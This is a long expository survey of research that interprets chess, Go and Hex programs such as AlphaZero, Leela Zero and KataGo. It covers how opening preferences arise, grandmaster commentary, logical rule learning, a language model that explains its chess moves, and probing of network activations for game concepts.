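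Until then, one of the two most common patterns had come from the 3-3 invasion of a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point. In the version of 20 May, the invasion was still more common than the knight's-move approach to such a stone, by about three to two. Half a day later, a new version replaced it after winning 231 games to 180. In the new version's games, the most common pattern came from the approach, and the invasion fell to tenth place, then to twelfth in the next version.

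Invading and approaching are both ways to play against a stone on the 4-4 point, so having fewer such stones could not by itself reverse which of the two moves is more common. The program's choice between them probably changed.

Even so, the analyst would not say that ELF caused the change, because it was unclear whether games involving ELF had been used to train these versions. Wu later noted that Leela Zero had used data from ELF's networks at various points and had probably learned faster as a result, but Wu does not say which versions the data affected.

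There are other reasons to be cautious about crediting ELF with the change. The invasion had already become less popular and recovered before ELF arrived. Some patterns became popular in a single version and then disappeared, so a sudden change is not unusual. Most importantly, there was no second Leela Zero that continued without ELF. The record shows that Leela Zero had not settled on the invasion for good, but not whether it would have stopped favoring it anyway as it improved.

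Someone could settle the question by taking the last network from before ELF and continuing its training with and without ELF's games, using several seeds for each. Counting the patterns in ELF's own games would also help. If ELF invaded at the 3-3 point as often as Leela Zero did, its games would be an unlikely source of the change.

### Learning from human games

The original AlphaGo trained on human games before it played against itself. Baker and Fan (2017) write in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that the program knew modern joseki and usually followed them. It departed from them in a complicated family of corner sequences called the Magic Sword, where it often gave up access to the outside in return for territory. It also invaded early at the 3-3 point and left out several exchanges that the textbook sequence includes. Human players had long considered the textbook version unsuitable for the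 opening because it gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board.

There is good evidence that AlphaGo's departures from human joseki came from self-play, but weaker evidence that the joseki it followed came from the human games it trained on. AlphaGo Zero played some of the same joseki without training on human games, so AlphaGo might have found them without human help too. The two programs also differ in more than their training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

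A preference for a move is easier to trace in a network that only imitates people, such as Maia-3, because it almost certainly comes from the human games used in training. This does not explain why people chose the move. They may have found it strong, copied a champion or learned it from a book, and the network would learn the same preference in each case.

People had long thought the Berlin slightly worse for Black than 3...a6, so its return to fashion after 2000 would allow a direct test. A researcher could train several networks on games from before 2000 and several on later games, using the same number of games and players of similar strength. If fashion is the source, the later networks should give 3...Nf6 a much higher probability.

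## Explanations written by expert players, rule learners and language models

Retraining a program can show what a preference depends on, but it does not describe the preference in terms chess players use. Strong players have written descriptions in those terms after studying the programs' games, and researchers have built systems that generate them as logical rules or prose. Such an explanation can be accurate about the position and useful to other players without identifying why the program chose its move.

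### Kramnik's reading of AlphaZero's games

McGrath and colleagues had early AlphaZero checkpoints play each other: step 16,000 against step 32,000, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000. Kramnik read a random sample of 100 games from each pairing and described how the two sides differed. He did this before seeing the researchers' measurements, so he could not have based his descriptions on them.

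In the first pairing, the main difference was in judging material. The 16,000-step version misjudged what the pieces were worth in complicated positions and lost games through bad exchanges. The 32,000-step version valued material well but misjudged king safety. It underestimated the 64,000-step version's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. It could accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference between the last two versions in positional play and endgames.

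A separate analysis produced a similar order. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's value estimates from Stockfish's scores for material, king safety and other concepts. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. This agreement is good evidence of when and how AlphaZero's play changed, although Kramnik was the only reader and another grandmaster might have picked out different themes. It is weaker evidence of what changed in the computation, because a program that had learned to look one move further ahead would also defend its king better, even if it had not improved at judging king safety in general.

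### Whether tactical skill came first

Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before positional play. Tactics are short sequences that win material or force checkmate, whereas positional play builds an advantage over many moves. McGrath and colleagues suggest that search depth explains this order. Early in training, the policy spreads its probability over many moves, so a search of fixed size cannot go deep. As the policy learns to give bad moves less probability, the search reaches further ahead and can begin to evaluate slow plans.

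To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten tactical opening lines, including the Najdorf Sicilian and the King's Indian, and ten positional ones, including the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined. According to chess theory, all of them are equal for both sides. Each pair of checkpoints played 100 games from every line, or 1,000 per set, at about one second per move.

| Checkpoints | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Estimated gain in Elo points |
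|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The gain was larger in the tactical openings both times, but only by 22 and 29 points. If all the games were independent, these differences would have standard errors of about 18 and 12 points, so chance could easily explain the first. The second is less likely to be due to chance, but each set contained only ten lines, and other lines might have given a different result.

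Draws further complicate the comparison, because the positional openings produced more of them and draws pull a rating difference towards zero. Among decisive games, the later version won a larger share in the positional openings than in the others (98% versus 95% in the first pairing, and 91% versus 81% in the second). The result may therefore reflect how often these openings end in draws more than which skill AlphaZero learned first.

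The timing is also a problem. If positional skill developed later, the positional openings should eventually show the larger gain as that skill catches up. They had not done so by step 128,000, and the test did not cover the remaining 872,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial evidence and acknowledge other possible explanations.

### Good reasons for an early invasion

Baker and the professional Go player Fan gave good reasons why AlphaGo could leave out the textbook exchanges when it invaded a corner early at the 3-3 point. Without the exchanges the corner is slightly less secure, but the invader can still save it by escaping along the side or by completing the sequence later. In the meantime the invader has gained territory and given the opponent only moderate influence over the rest of the board. Other players could check this reasoning, and at least one professional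 soon tried the idea in an official game.

Baker and Fan's argument about the advantage that the move brings explains AlphaGo's choice only if that advantage affected the program, either through the search before the move or through the training that shaped its policy and value. This could well have happened. If leaving out the exchanges won slightly more games, self-play would have reinforced leaving them out, even if nothing in the network represented the two ways of saving the corner. But AlphaGo might also have played the move because it overvalued corner territory, or because chance had favoured one of several equally good sequences, and Baker and Fan's reasons for the move would still be just as good.

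A good reason also cannot explain by itself why a preference changes. In Leela Zero's self-play games, the 3-3 invasion became common and later declined, although the reason for leaving out the exchanges was as strong at the end as at the beginning.

The same problem arises in the Ruy Lopez, where two of the four AlphaZero runs settled on 3...a6 and two on the Berlin. A good argument for either reply would not explain why a particular run preferred it. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, Nielsen (2019), who headed the analytical team of Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, finds AlphaZero's preference for the solid Berlin hard to reconcile with its reputation for aggression. The only reason Nielsen sees for the preference is that the Berlin is a good or even optimal choice. That would not explain why the other two runs settled on 3...a6.

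### The march of the rook's pawn

The most detailed expert account of AlphaZero's play is the book *Game Changer*, by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan (2019). One chapter covers a recurring plan in which AlphaZero advances the pawn in front of its rook and plants it close to the opposing king.

Nielsen explains the plan through a 2019 game between Carlsen and Shakhriyar Mamedyarov. Carlsen advanced his pawn from h4 to h6 and drove a black bishop into the corner on h8, where it crowded its own king. If Black tried to make room by advancing the f-pawn, White could often reply with a deadly check along the diagonal from a2 to g8. Carlsen was a pawn down and had no immediate threats, but Nielsen considered Black strategically lost. Mamedyarov still escaped with a draw. AlphaZero had won a test game with the same plan after the queens had left the board. The explanation captures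 something true about chess, since people can use the plan successfully, but this does not show that AlphaZero pushes the pawn in order to confine the king.

Sadler and Regan had better evidence than most commentators. They had access to unpublished games and AlphaZero's evaluations, and according to Nielsen, DeepMind's team helped them confirm or refute their hypotheses. They still acknowledge that they cannot understand exactly how AlphaZero thinks.

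Predicting a move is a harder test of understanding than explaining it afterwards. In one game, AlphaZero had given up two pawns near the opposing king, and Sadler expected it to line up its pieces on one of the files this opened, but it forced open the centre instead. In another game, he expected it to exchange a bishop for a knight, but it gave away an advanced rook's pawn that he regarded as one of its strongest assets. He could explain both decisions once he had seen them. A book is more likely to include surprising moves, so these two cases do not show how often his predictions failed.

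For the first of these games, Sadler and Regan also print figures from the search. At move 30, the policy gave its highest probability, 29.8%, to a bishop retreat, and only 10.2% to pushing a pawn to d5. After the search had examined 64 positions, it estimated White's expected score at 60.1% after the retreat and 87.1% after the pawn move. These figures record part of the computation that chose the move, which commentary written afterwards cannot do, but they do not show why the network valued the pawn move so highly.

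Knowing how a game was set up can also change how we interpret it. *Game Changer* analyses a pawn sacrifice by AlphaZero as Black, 10...f4, in an opening that Carlsen later played. Nielsen points out that the program had not chosen to enter that position, because the opening moves up to 9...f5 were fixed in advance. AlphaZero then rated the sacrifice as the best available move in a position it considered unfavourable. Someone who saw only the moves could wrongly conclude that the program favours sacrifices.

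A program's winning record can also distort a description of its style. Sadler and Regan observe that AlphaZero seems to value free squares around its king more than conventional engines do. Nielsen notes that some of this is expected late in the game, because AlphaZero wins more often than it loses and a checkmated king has no free squares. The same tendency in the opening is better evidence of a real preference.

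### Chess tactics as logical rules

Unlike a commentator's phrase such as "confining the king", a logical rule leaves no room for judgement about when it applies. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) builds on inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for such rules. The learner receives background facts, examples of a concept and counterexamples, and looks for a rule that, together with the facts, covers every example and no counterexample. For example, it can learn that a knight moves in an L shape from legal moves such as d4 to c6 and impossible ones such as d4 to b6, provided that the facts include which squares are an L apart.

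Krishnan and Martens took seven patterns that a system called PAL had learned in this way in 1992 and adapted them to recommend moves. For example, the fork rule applies when a piece can move to a square from which it attacks the king and another piece, and it recommends that move. They tested the rules on 325,830 positions from games on the chess site Lichess, using two measures. Coverage is the share of positions in which a rule applies. Divergence measures how far the recommended moves fall short of an engine's best moves, according to the engine's own evaluation:

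divergence = average of Σ error(i) / log₂(1 + i)

Here i is a move's place in the rule's list of up to three recommendations, and the average covers the positions where the rule applies. An error in the first move has full weight, an error in the second has 63% of that weight, and an error in the third has 50%. Krishnan and Martens compared the rules with Stockfish and with a version of Maia that imitates beginners, and limited both engines to looking one move ahead.

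| Rule | Coverage | Divergence from Stockfish | Divergence from Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten a piece | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Give check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Discovered check | about 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

Five of the seven rules came closer to Maia than random moves did, but all seven were further from Stockfish than random moves were. Krishnan and Martens conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play. One likely reason is that the definitions leave out a move's consequences. As worded, the check rule recommends a check even if the opponent can capture the checking piece.

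The comparison with random moves is not quite fair, because the random moves came from all the positions, while each rule's moves came only from positions where it applied. Mistakes may do more harm in positions that allow a check or a fork. Scoring random moves separately on each rule's positions would remove this problem.

PAL's rules came from hand-picked concepts and hand-labelled examples. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) instead learned rules from play. They trained on 1,297 moves by beginners and tested on 100 others. The rules imitated the beginners better than random moves did, with Stockfish used to measure the distance between moves. The paper cites nothing later than 2023, so the work is probably older than its date suggests.

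Neither paper reports rules learned from a self-play program, but the method would allow it. A researcher could use a network's moves as examples and the moves it rejected as counterexamples. The resulting rule would give exact predictions about new positions, which could be wrong. Even if they were all correct, the network might be computing its moves in some other way, as with the three programs that all brought the queen out early.

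### Queen, a language model that reads a chess network

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a system developed at Princeton University that plays chess and explains its moves in prose. Queen joins a small general-purpose language model to BT5, one of Leela's networks. Added layers let the language model draw on BT5's activations while it writes. The researchers first trained these layers on factual questions, such as which pieces can give check or where the pieces will stand after a series of moves.

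They then trained the model on about 8,400 explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and put it through seven rounds of improvement. In each round, the model proposed three moves in a position and explained the position after each one. Another language model merged the three explanations into one for the original position. The researchers discarded the merged explanation if its main line was worse than the model's original line, and trained the model on the ones they kept.

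Queen's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 on Lichess's scale, where the median grandmaster has 2,730. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2,071 in the same test. Each rating comes from only 32 games, so its standard error could be as much as 80 points, but Queen's gain is far larger.

To measure what the chess network contributes, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a written list of the pieces and their squares. They made this comparison before the seven rounds because repeating those would have taken a lot of resources. The rating was 1,782 with the network and 514 without it. A model that lost all 32 of its games also received 514, so that figure is best read as the method's minimum. The first move was free of serious mistakes in 73.9% of puzzles with the network and 9.7% without it. The network was clearly essential at that stage, but there is no figure for the finished Queen's strength without it.

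Queen's explanations were less reliable than its moves. In 1,000 positions from human games, the first move from the final version of Queen avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but the whole line it predicted did so only 66.6% of the time. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, rated Queen's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for its own explanations. In one published sample, Queen describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

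Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that Queen merely copies the move preferred by the chess network Leela and invents a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This is evidence against simple copying, but Queen could still invent justifications for moves it chose itself.

Two details make that possibility worth taking seriously. In the training examples, a comparison of numerical evaluations determined the best move before the merging model wrote its explanation, and the model was instructed not to overrule the numbers because of the prose. In the printed sample, Queen names 13. Qc2 as the best move before explaining why two alternatives are worse. Because a language model writes its text in order, that written comparison could not have influenced the choice, although the model may have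 made a similar comparison in its activations.

### Testing whether stated reasons affect the move

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects how the system reached its decision. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the moves, predicted lines and prose that Queen produced, but did not test whether its stated reasons were faithful.

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested other language models more directly, using 200 endgame puzzles. She removed the names of moves from their explanations and asked a second model to identify the move each explanation defended. If an explanation contains the real reasons for a move, it should help the second model identify that move.

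The masked explanation helped very little. In a controlled test on 50 of the puzzles, one model identified the chosen move 4.7% of the time from the board alone and 7.3% of the time with the masked explanation. With the move names left in, it identified the move 68% of the time. But the model often failed to name any move, so some of the failures may reflect its weakness at chess. Parfenova treats the test as indirect evidence about faithfulness, since a reader's success or failure does not reveal the computation that produced the move.

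Explanations can nevertheless influence a choice of move. When Parfenova gave a language model short explanations taken from other puzzles, the correct move was among its three most probable moves 26% of the time, down from 42%. A researcher could test Queen in the same way by inserting a false claim into its analysis before it names a move, for instance that a defended pawn is undefended, and checking whether its choice changes to match.

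## Finding chess and Go concepts in a network's activations

Researchers can examine a network's activations, the numbers it calculates for a position, to get closer to the computation behind a move than written explanations do. Their main tool is the probe, a small separate model trained to predict a human concept from those numbers. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept. Showing that the network uses this information when it favours a move requires further evidence.

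### How a probe works

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. One of their examples is the bishop pair:

c(position) = 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

Most of their concepts are more complicated. Some are parts of the formula Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions, such as its scores for mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers programmed another 116, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. Because every concept is a piece of code, a computer can label any number of positions.

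The researchers took 100,000 human games from the ChessBase database and removed duplicate positions. For a typical concept they used 100,000 positions to train the probe and another 30,000 to test it. They ran each position through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations of one layer. The probe combines these into a single prediction:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the result into a probability. Training leaves the network alone and adjusts only w and b, to minimise

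average of (g(z) − c)² + λ · Σ |wᵢ|

The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. A more powerful probe might compute the concept itself from the positions of the pieces, but this one can only add up weighted activations. If it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to identify the concept.

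McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint, and scored each one on the test positions. For numerical concepts the score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the share of correct answers so that guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

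### What the controls rule out

A probe's high score on a layer does not always show that the network has computed the concept. A probe could usually detect the bishop pair, for example, by counting bishops in the raw input. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of probe on the input for comparison. Whether a player can capture the opposing queen is much harder to detect from the input, because the answer depends on combinations of squares: an attacking piece, the queen, and no obstacle between them. If a probe detects this in a later layer but not in the input, the network has made the information easier to read.

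The position already determines the value of every concept, so the network cannot have added that information. McGrath and colleagues compare this with an encrypted picture, which contains everything in the original but is useless to a viewer.

The researchers also probed the untrained network as a control, because even random parameters turn the 7,616 numbers of the input into 16,384 new ones, which might give a probe more features to use. Finally, they trained probes to predict random numbers instead of concepts. These probes scored zero in every layer and at every checkpoint, so the method does not find patterns in noise.

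### When and where chess concepts become readable

Probe scores for many concepts were low in the input and the untrained network, and stayed low in every layer until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, they rose steeply across the early layers and typically levelled off by the tenth. Probes began to predict Stockfish's overall score for a position after 16,000 steps. By step 64,000, the probe on the tenth layer explained more than three quarters of the variation in that score (r² above 0.75), although Stockfish had played no part in AlphaZero's training.

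The concept of an opponent threatening checkmate on the next move became easier to read from the activations all the way through the network. Detecting this threat requires looking one move ahead, and researchers have since probed other chess networks for moves further in the future.

In the trained network, Stockfish's score for threats was easiest to read in an early layer and much harder in later ones. The difference in material followed a similar pattern. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Anyone who examined only the last layer would have missed it. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read in every layer. The penalty on the probe's weights may be partly responsible, because there are more pawns than any other type of piece and a probe needs many weights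 to track them.

Some of the probes' largest errors had a common cause. In 12 test positions, the probes predicted a Stockfish score far too favourable to White, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish searches further when an exchange is under way, so its formula does not have to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does have to account for this. A probe's low score may therefore reflect how an engine's programmers defined a concept rather than a gap in what the network represents.

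### Material first, king safety later

The formula whose results resembled Kramnik's account of AlphaZero's progress works in the opposite direction from a probe. It starts from the concepts and predicts the network's value estimate:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1. Each weight describes how strongly the value estimate varies with one concept when the others stay the same. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each checkpoint, using three training runs.

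In the 2022 version of their study, McGrath and colleagues report that material and space had weights reliably different from zero by step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility followed only after step 8,000, and their weights did not grow much until step 32,000. The 2021 preprint had put material at 16,000 steps and space late in training. Both versions place material before king safety, threats and mobility, so that part of the order is more dependable. When the researchers used only piece counts, the relative values of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens approached those in chess manuals after 128,000 steps.

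These weights can be misleading because the concepts overlap. A side with an extra rook usually also has more available moves, so a formula can assign mobility some of the weight that belongs to material.

### Why the timing does not explain an opening

AlphaZero's policy shifted toward standard openings around the time many concepts became readable in its activations. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the concepts enabled the network to recognise good openings, but the timing would be the same if better self-play games had improved the openings and the concepts independently.

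The change in openings could also have helped the network learn the concepts. Once both sides open sensibly, their games reach positions in which king safety and mobility decide the result, and the network trains on those positions. The first moves began to shift at about step 25,000, slightly before the steep rise in many of the concepts, but the onset of a gradual change is hard to date, so the timing doesn't establish which influenced the other.

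General concepts are also unlikely to explain a specific choice. The AlphaZero runs that differed on the Ruy Lopez seem to have learned much the same general chess concepts, so these concepts cannot explain the difference.

An experimenter could test the hypothesis by training two groups of networks before self-play begins, one to predict mobility and king safety and the other to predict something irrelevant to good play. If the first group then settled on standard openings sooner, the concepts would have contributed. That result would explain when standard openings appeared, but not why a network came to prefer one of two sound replies.

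### Words from Go commentary

Stockfish has ready-made code for many chess concepts, but Go has no equivalent for looser ideas such as influence. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used human reviewers' comments instead. Their dataset had 9,524 games on full-sized boards and 458,182 comments, all from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers had annotated weaker players' games. They trained a probe to predict whether the comment on a position contained a given word, using the activations of a network that had seen only the board.

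The researchers chose 30 common Go terms and examined two networks, one trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained through self-play. They evaluated the probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains the term than to a random position whose comment does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
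|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | An attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | An established corner sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | A repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | A row of adjacent stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | A threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Up | Towards the centre of the board | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were easier to predict than 60 ordinary control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. The low scores are partly due to the comments, since reviewers rarely mention an atari that everyone can see, and "up" has many meanings outside Go. Patterns that a program could detect by fixed rules, such as walls and cuts, averaged 0.96 and 0.98 in the two networks. These patterns were easiest to read in the early layers, and the words in later layers.

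The result for joseki does not show that either network has a concept of joseki. Reviewers mostly discuss corner sequences early in the game, when there are few stones on the board, so a probe could do fairly well by estimating the number of stones. Comparing only positions with the same move number would remove this cue. The link between a word and what the probe detects can also be indirect. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, about as high as joseki, probably because it tends to occur alongside particular Go terms.

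Probes for joseki scored the same on both networks, although one network learned by imitation and the other from self-play. A probe's score therefore does not show how a network acquired its information about a pattern. Tomlin and colleagues describe probing as a method for finding correlations and do not claim that the networks use the information the probes found.

McGrath and colleagues discuss the same problem in chess. Testing on unseen positions shows that a probe's cue is reliable, but the cue may only accompany the concept. They considered changing the concept and observing the effect, but found it hard to change one concept alone. Suppose a black queen is open to capture and also shields its king from an attack along a line. Moving the queen off the line to safety would put the king in check, so two concepts would change at once. Altering the activations would show more directly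 whether the network uses them, but it might put the network into a state that no real position produces.

### Testing use as well as presence in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two sides. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a draw is impossible. One of the first patterns players learn is the bridge, two pieces that their owner can connect through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

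Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, examined an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9-by-9 board. At 21 checkpoints, they tested whether the network's activations represent each of nine patterns and whether the agent can use that pattern to win.

For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and others with its pieces scattered at random. They compared each probe with a second one that used the same boards after their cells had been shuffled, with the same shuffle applied to every board. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but their shapes have no meaning in Hex. If a probe did equally well on both kinds of board, it would have learned the labels from the arrangement of pieces, without using the network's knowledge of the game. The probes did considerably better on the unshuffled boards.

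To test whether the agent could use each pattern, the researchers built 100 boards per pattern in which the game depended on it. With a bridge, for example, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the agent wins if it fills the other and loses otherwise. The agent began to improve about halfway through training, and by the end it could use all the connecting patterns to win. The search passed the tests at earlier checkpoints than the policy did on its own.

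Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers concepts before the network learns them. This fits how such agents train, since the policy learns from the search's visit counts. But the game is nearly over in these test positions, so a search could find the winning reply by trying out moves, without any concept of a bridge. The policy's later success is better evidence of a concept, because the policy chooses its move without trying any out.

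Probes detected a pattern best in the final layers when it could win the game at once, and in the middle layers when it was useful but not yet decisive.

Every test position is one move from being decided, so an agent could pass all of them by following the single rule of blocking any chain that is about to win. Lovering and colleagues reply that success rates differed somewhat between patterns, and that the agent would still have to complete the pattern to block. They also acknowledge that they did not check whether the agent misplays the boards where its network fails to represent the pattern. Without that check, the two kinds of test show only that the network's representation of a pattern and the agent's use of it develop together.

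### The joint effect of groups of stones

All these probes look for concepts that people chose beforehand. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into a small number of recurring components, which does not require choosing concepts first. Some components matched recognisable features of the game, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, avoided a fixed list in a different way. They left the activations aside and measured how KataGo's value estimate changes when stones disappear from the board. Their scale is the logarithm of White's odds of winning, on which 0 means an even game. The joint effect of two stones A and B is

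effect(A, B) = v(both) − v(A alone) − v(B alone) + v(neither)

Suppose White's score is 0 without either stone, 0.2 with A, 0.3 with B and 1.1 with both. Together the stones are worth 0.6 more than their separate contributions. For larger groups the formula adds and subtracts in the same way over every possible subset:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

Here S is the group, T runs over all its subsets, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones in each. The effect appears only if every stone in the group is present. The researchers also allowed for effects that appear if any of the stones is present.

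The number of subsets doubles with each stone, so the researchers analysed only ten stones per position, five of each colour, which gave 1,024 different boards. They left the other stones in place. In the first results, many of the effects involved large groups that would hardly ever recur in another game. The researchers traced this to KataGo's estimates, which levelled off when one colour heavily outnumbered the other because KataGo had trained on positions with about as many white stones as black ones. After they corrected for this, smaller groups accounted for more of the total, and over 90% of the possible effects were close to zero. The remaining 100 to 250 effects reproduced KataGo's estimates for the 1,024 boards well.

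That was still too many to study one by one, so Zhou and colleagues chose 50 groups of stones with guidance from professional players. They calculated each group's contribution by giving it a proportional share of every effect that included it. For example, a group of three stones receives three fifths of an effect that involves those three and two others.

Many of the contributions made sense to the professionals. In one game, adding a white stone to a white shape lowered the shape's contribution, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other contributions puzzled them. In another game, two groups of four stones had three stones in common, but one group contributed +1.34 for White and the other −1.71. From an even game, a shift of +1.34 would raise White's chance of winning to 79%, and −1.71 would lower it to 15%.

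A puzzling shape might reflect something about Go that professionals have yet to learn. It might also come from the method, because removing up to ten stones from a real game leaves boards that no game would produce, and KataGo's estimates may be unreliable there. The shapes that did make sense are not strong evidence, since the players explained the numbers after seeing them. In a stricter test, the players would predict which groups favour White, or researchers would check whether a puzzling shape has the same effect in other games.

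### Extracting concepts that people lack

AlphaZero might also represent ideas that no player has named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They represented each concept as a direction in the activations, a list of weights much like a probe's. They derived these directions from AlphaZero's choices instead of human labels.

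They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. From the search in each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and several worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for the sparsest useful list of weights v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ contains the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a worse one. Such a direction stands for something that the chosen plan has more of throughout. Reversing the inequality finds things that the plan avoids.

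The researchers focused on layer 19 and a layer in the policy branch, where AlphaZero's games produced a wider range of activations than human games did. Across 17,184 positions from each set of games, the activations in layer 19 varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The raw positions varied in nearly the same number of independent directions for both (728 and 730).

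Most of the directions were not useful, and two filters removed them. The first, which removed 97.6% of the candidates, tested whether another network could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues took an earlier checkpoint that rarely agreed with the final network in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For the concepts that passed, the checkpoint learned as much from a small set of positions as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play, and far more than it did from random positions from AlphaZero's games.

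The second filter compared how well activations from AlphaZero's games and from human games could reconstruct each direction. It kept only directions that the AlphaZero activations always reconstructed better, removing 27.1% of those that had passed the first filter. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. The second filter measures what occurs in human games, which can differ from what people understand, since a player might know an idea but seldom have a chance to use it.

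In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, let Black's pawn drive it away, and only then retreated to e3. This left Black's pawn on h6, which weakened the king's defences. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose with the pawn on its original square. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but AlphaZero combined it with other ideas in a new way. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept.

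### Teaching grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts but no description of the concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase normally had four puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

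| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, scores rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error looks too small, because the usual calculation gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses in whole puzzles. With an error that large, the evidence for an improvement is moderate, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

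It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts or just started to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues argue that players at this level already search for unusual ideas, so a few examples should not change their approach much. A control group could have settled this by studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. The researchers included such a comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters, whose time was scarce.

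The study ties its concepts more closely to AlphaZero's decisions than ordinary probing does, because it derives each concept from the difference between lines the search chose and lines it rejected. But a direction that separates good plans from worse ones may not be the reason AlphaZero preferred them. The filters test whether a concept is useful to another player and rare in human games, and a concept could pass both without affecting AlphaZero's policy. The method also misses ideas that a single direction can't represent, and it assigns one concept to each plan when the plan may involve several.

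Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on both AlphaZero studies, showed in 2018 that popular methods of interpreting neural networks did not explain how the networks work. She then gave up trying to describe a whole network and turned to this approach, which aims to pass on at least part of its knowledge. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (November 2026) summarises this account of her research, which *MIT Technology Review* took from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins. Kim concedes that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, where researchers would hardly be content to solve a problem by a method they could not explain to their colleagues. The grandmasters had no such explanation either when they found more of AlphaZero's moves, because nobody had put the concepts into words.

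## Altering a network's activations to see what changes its move

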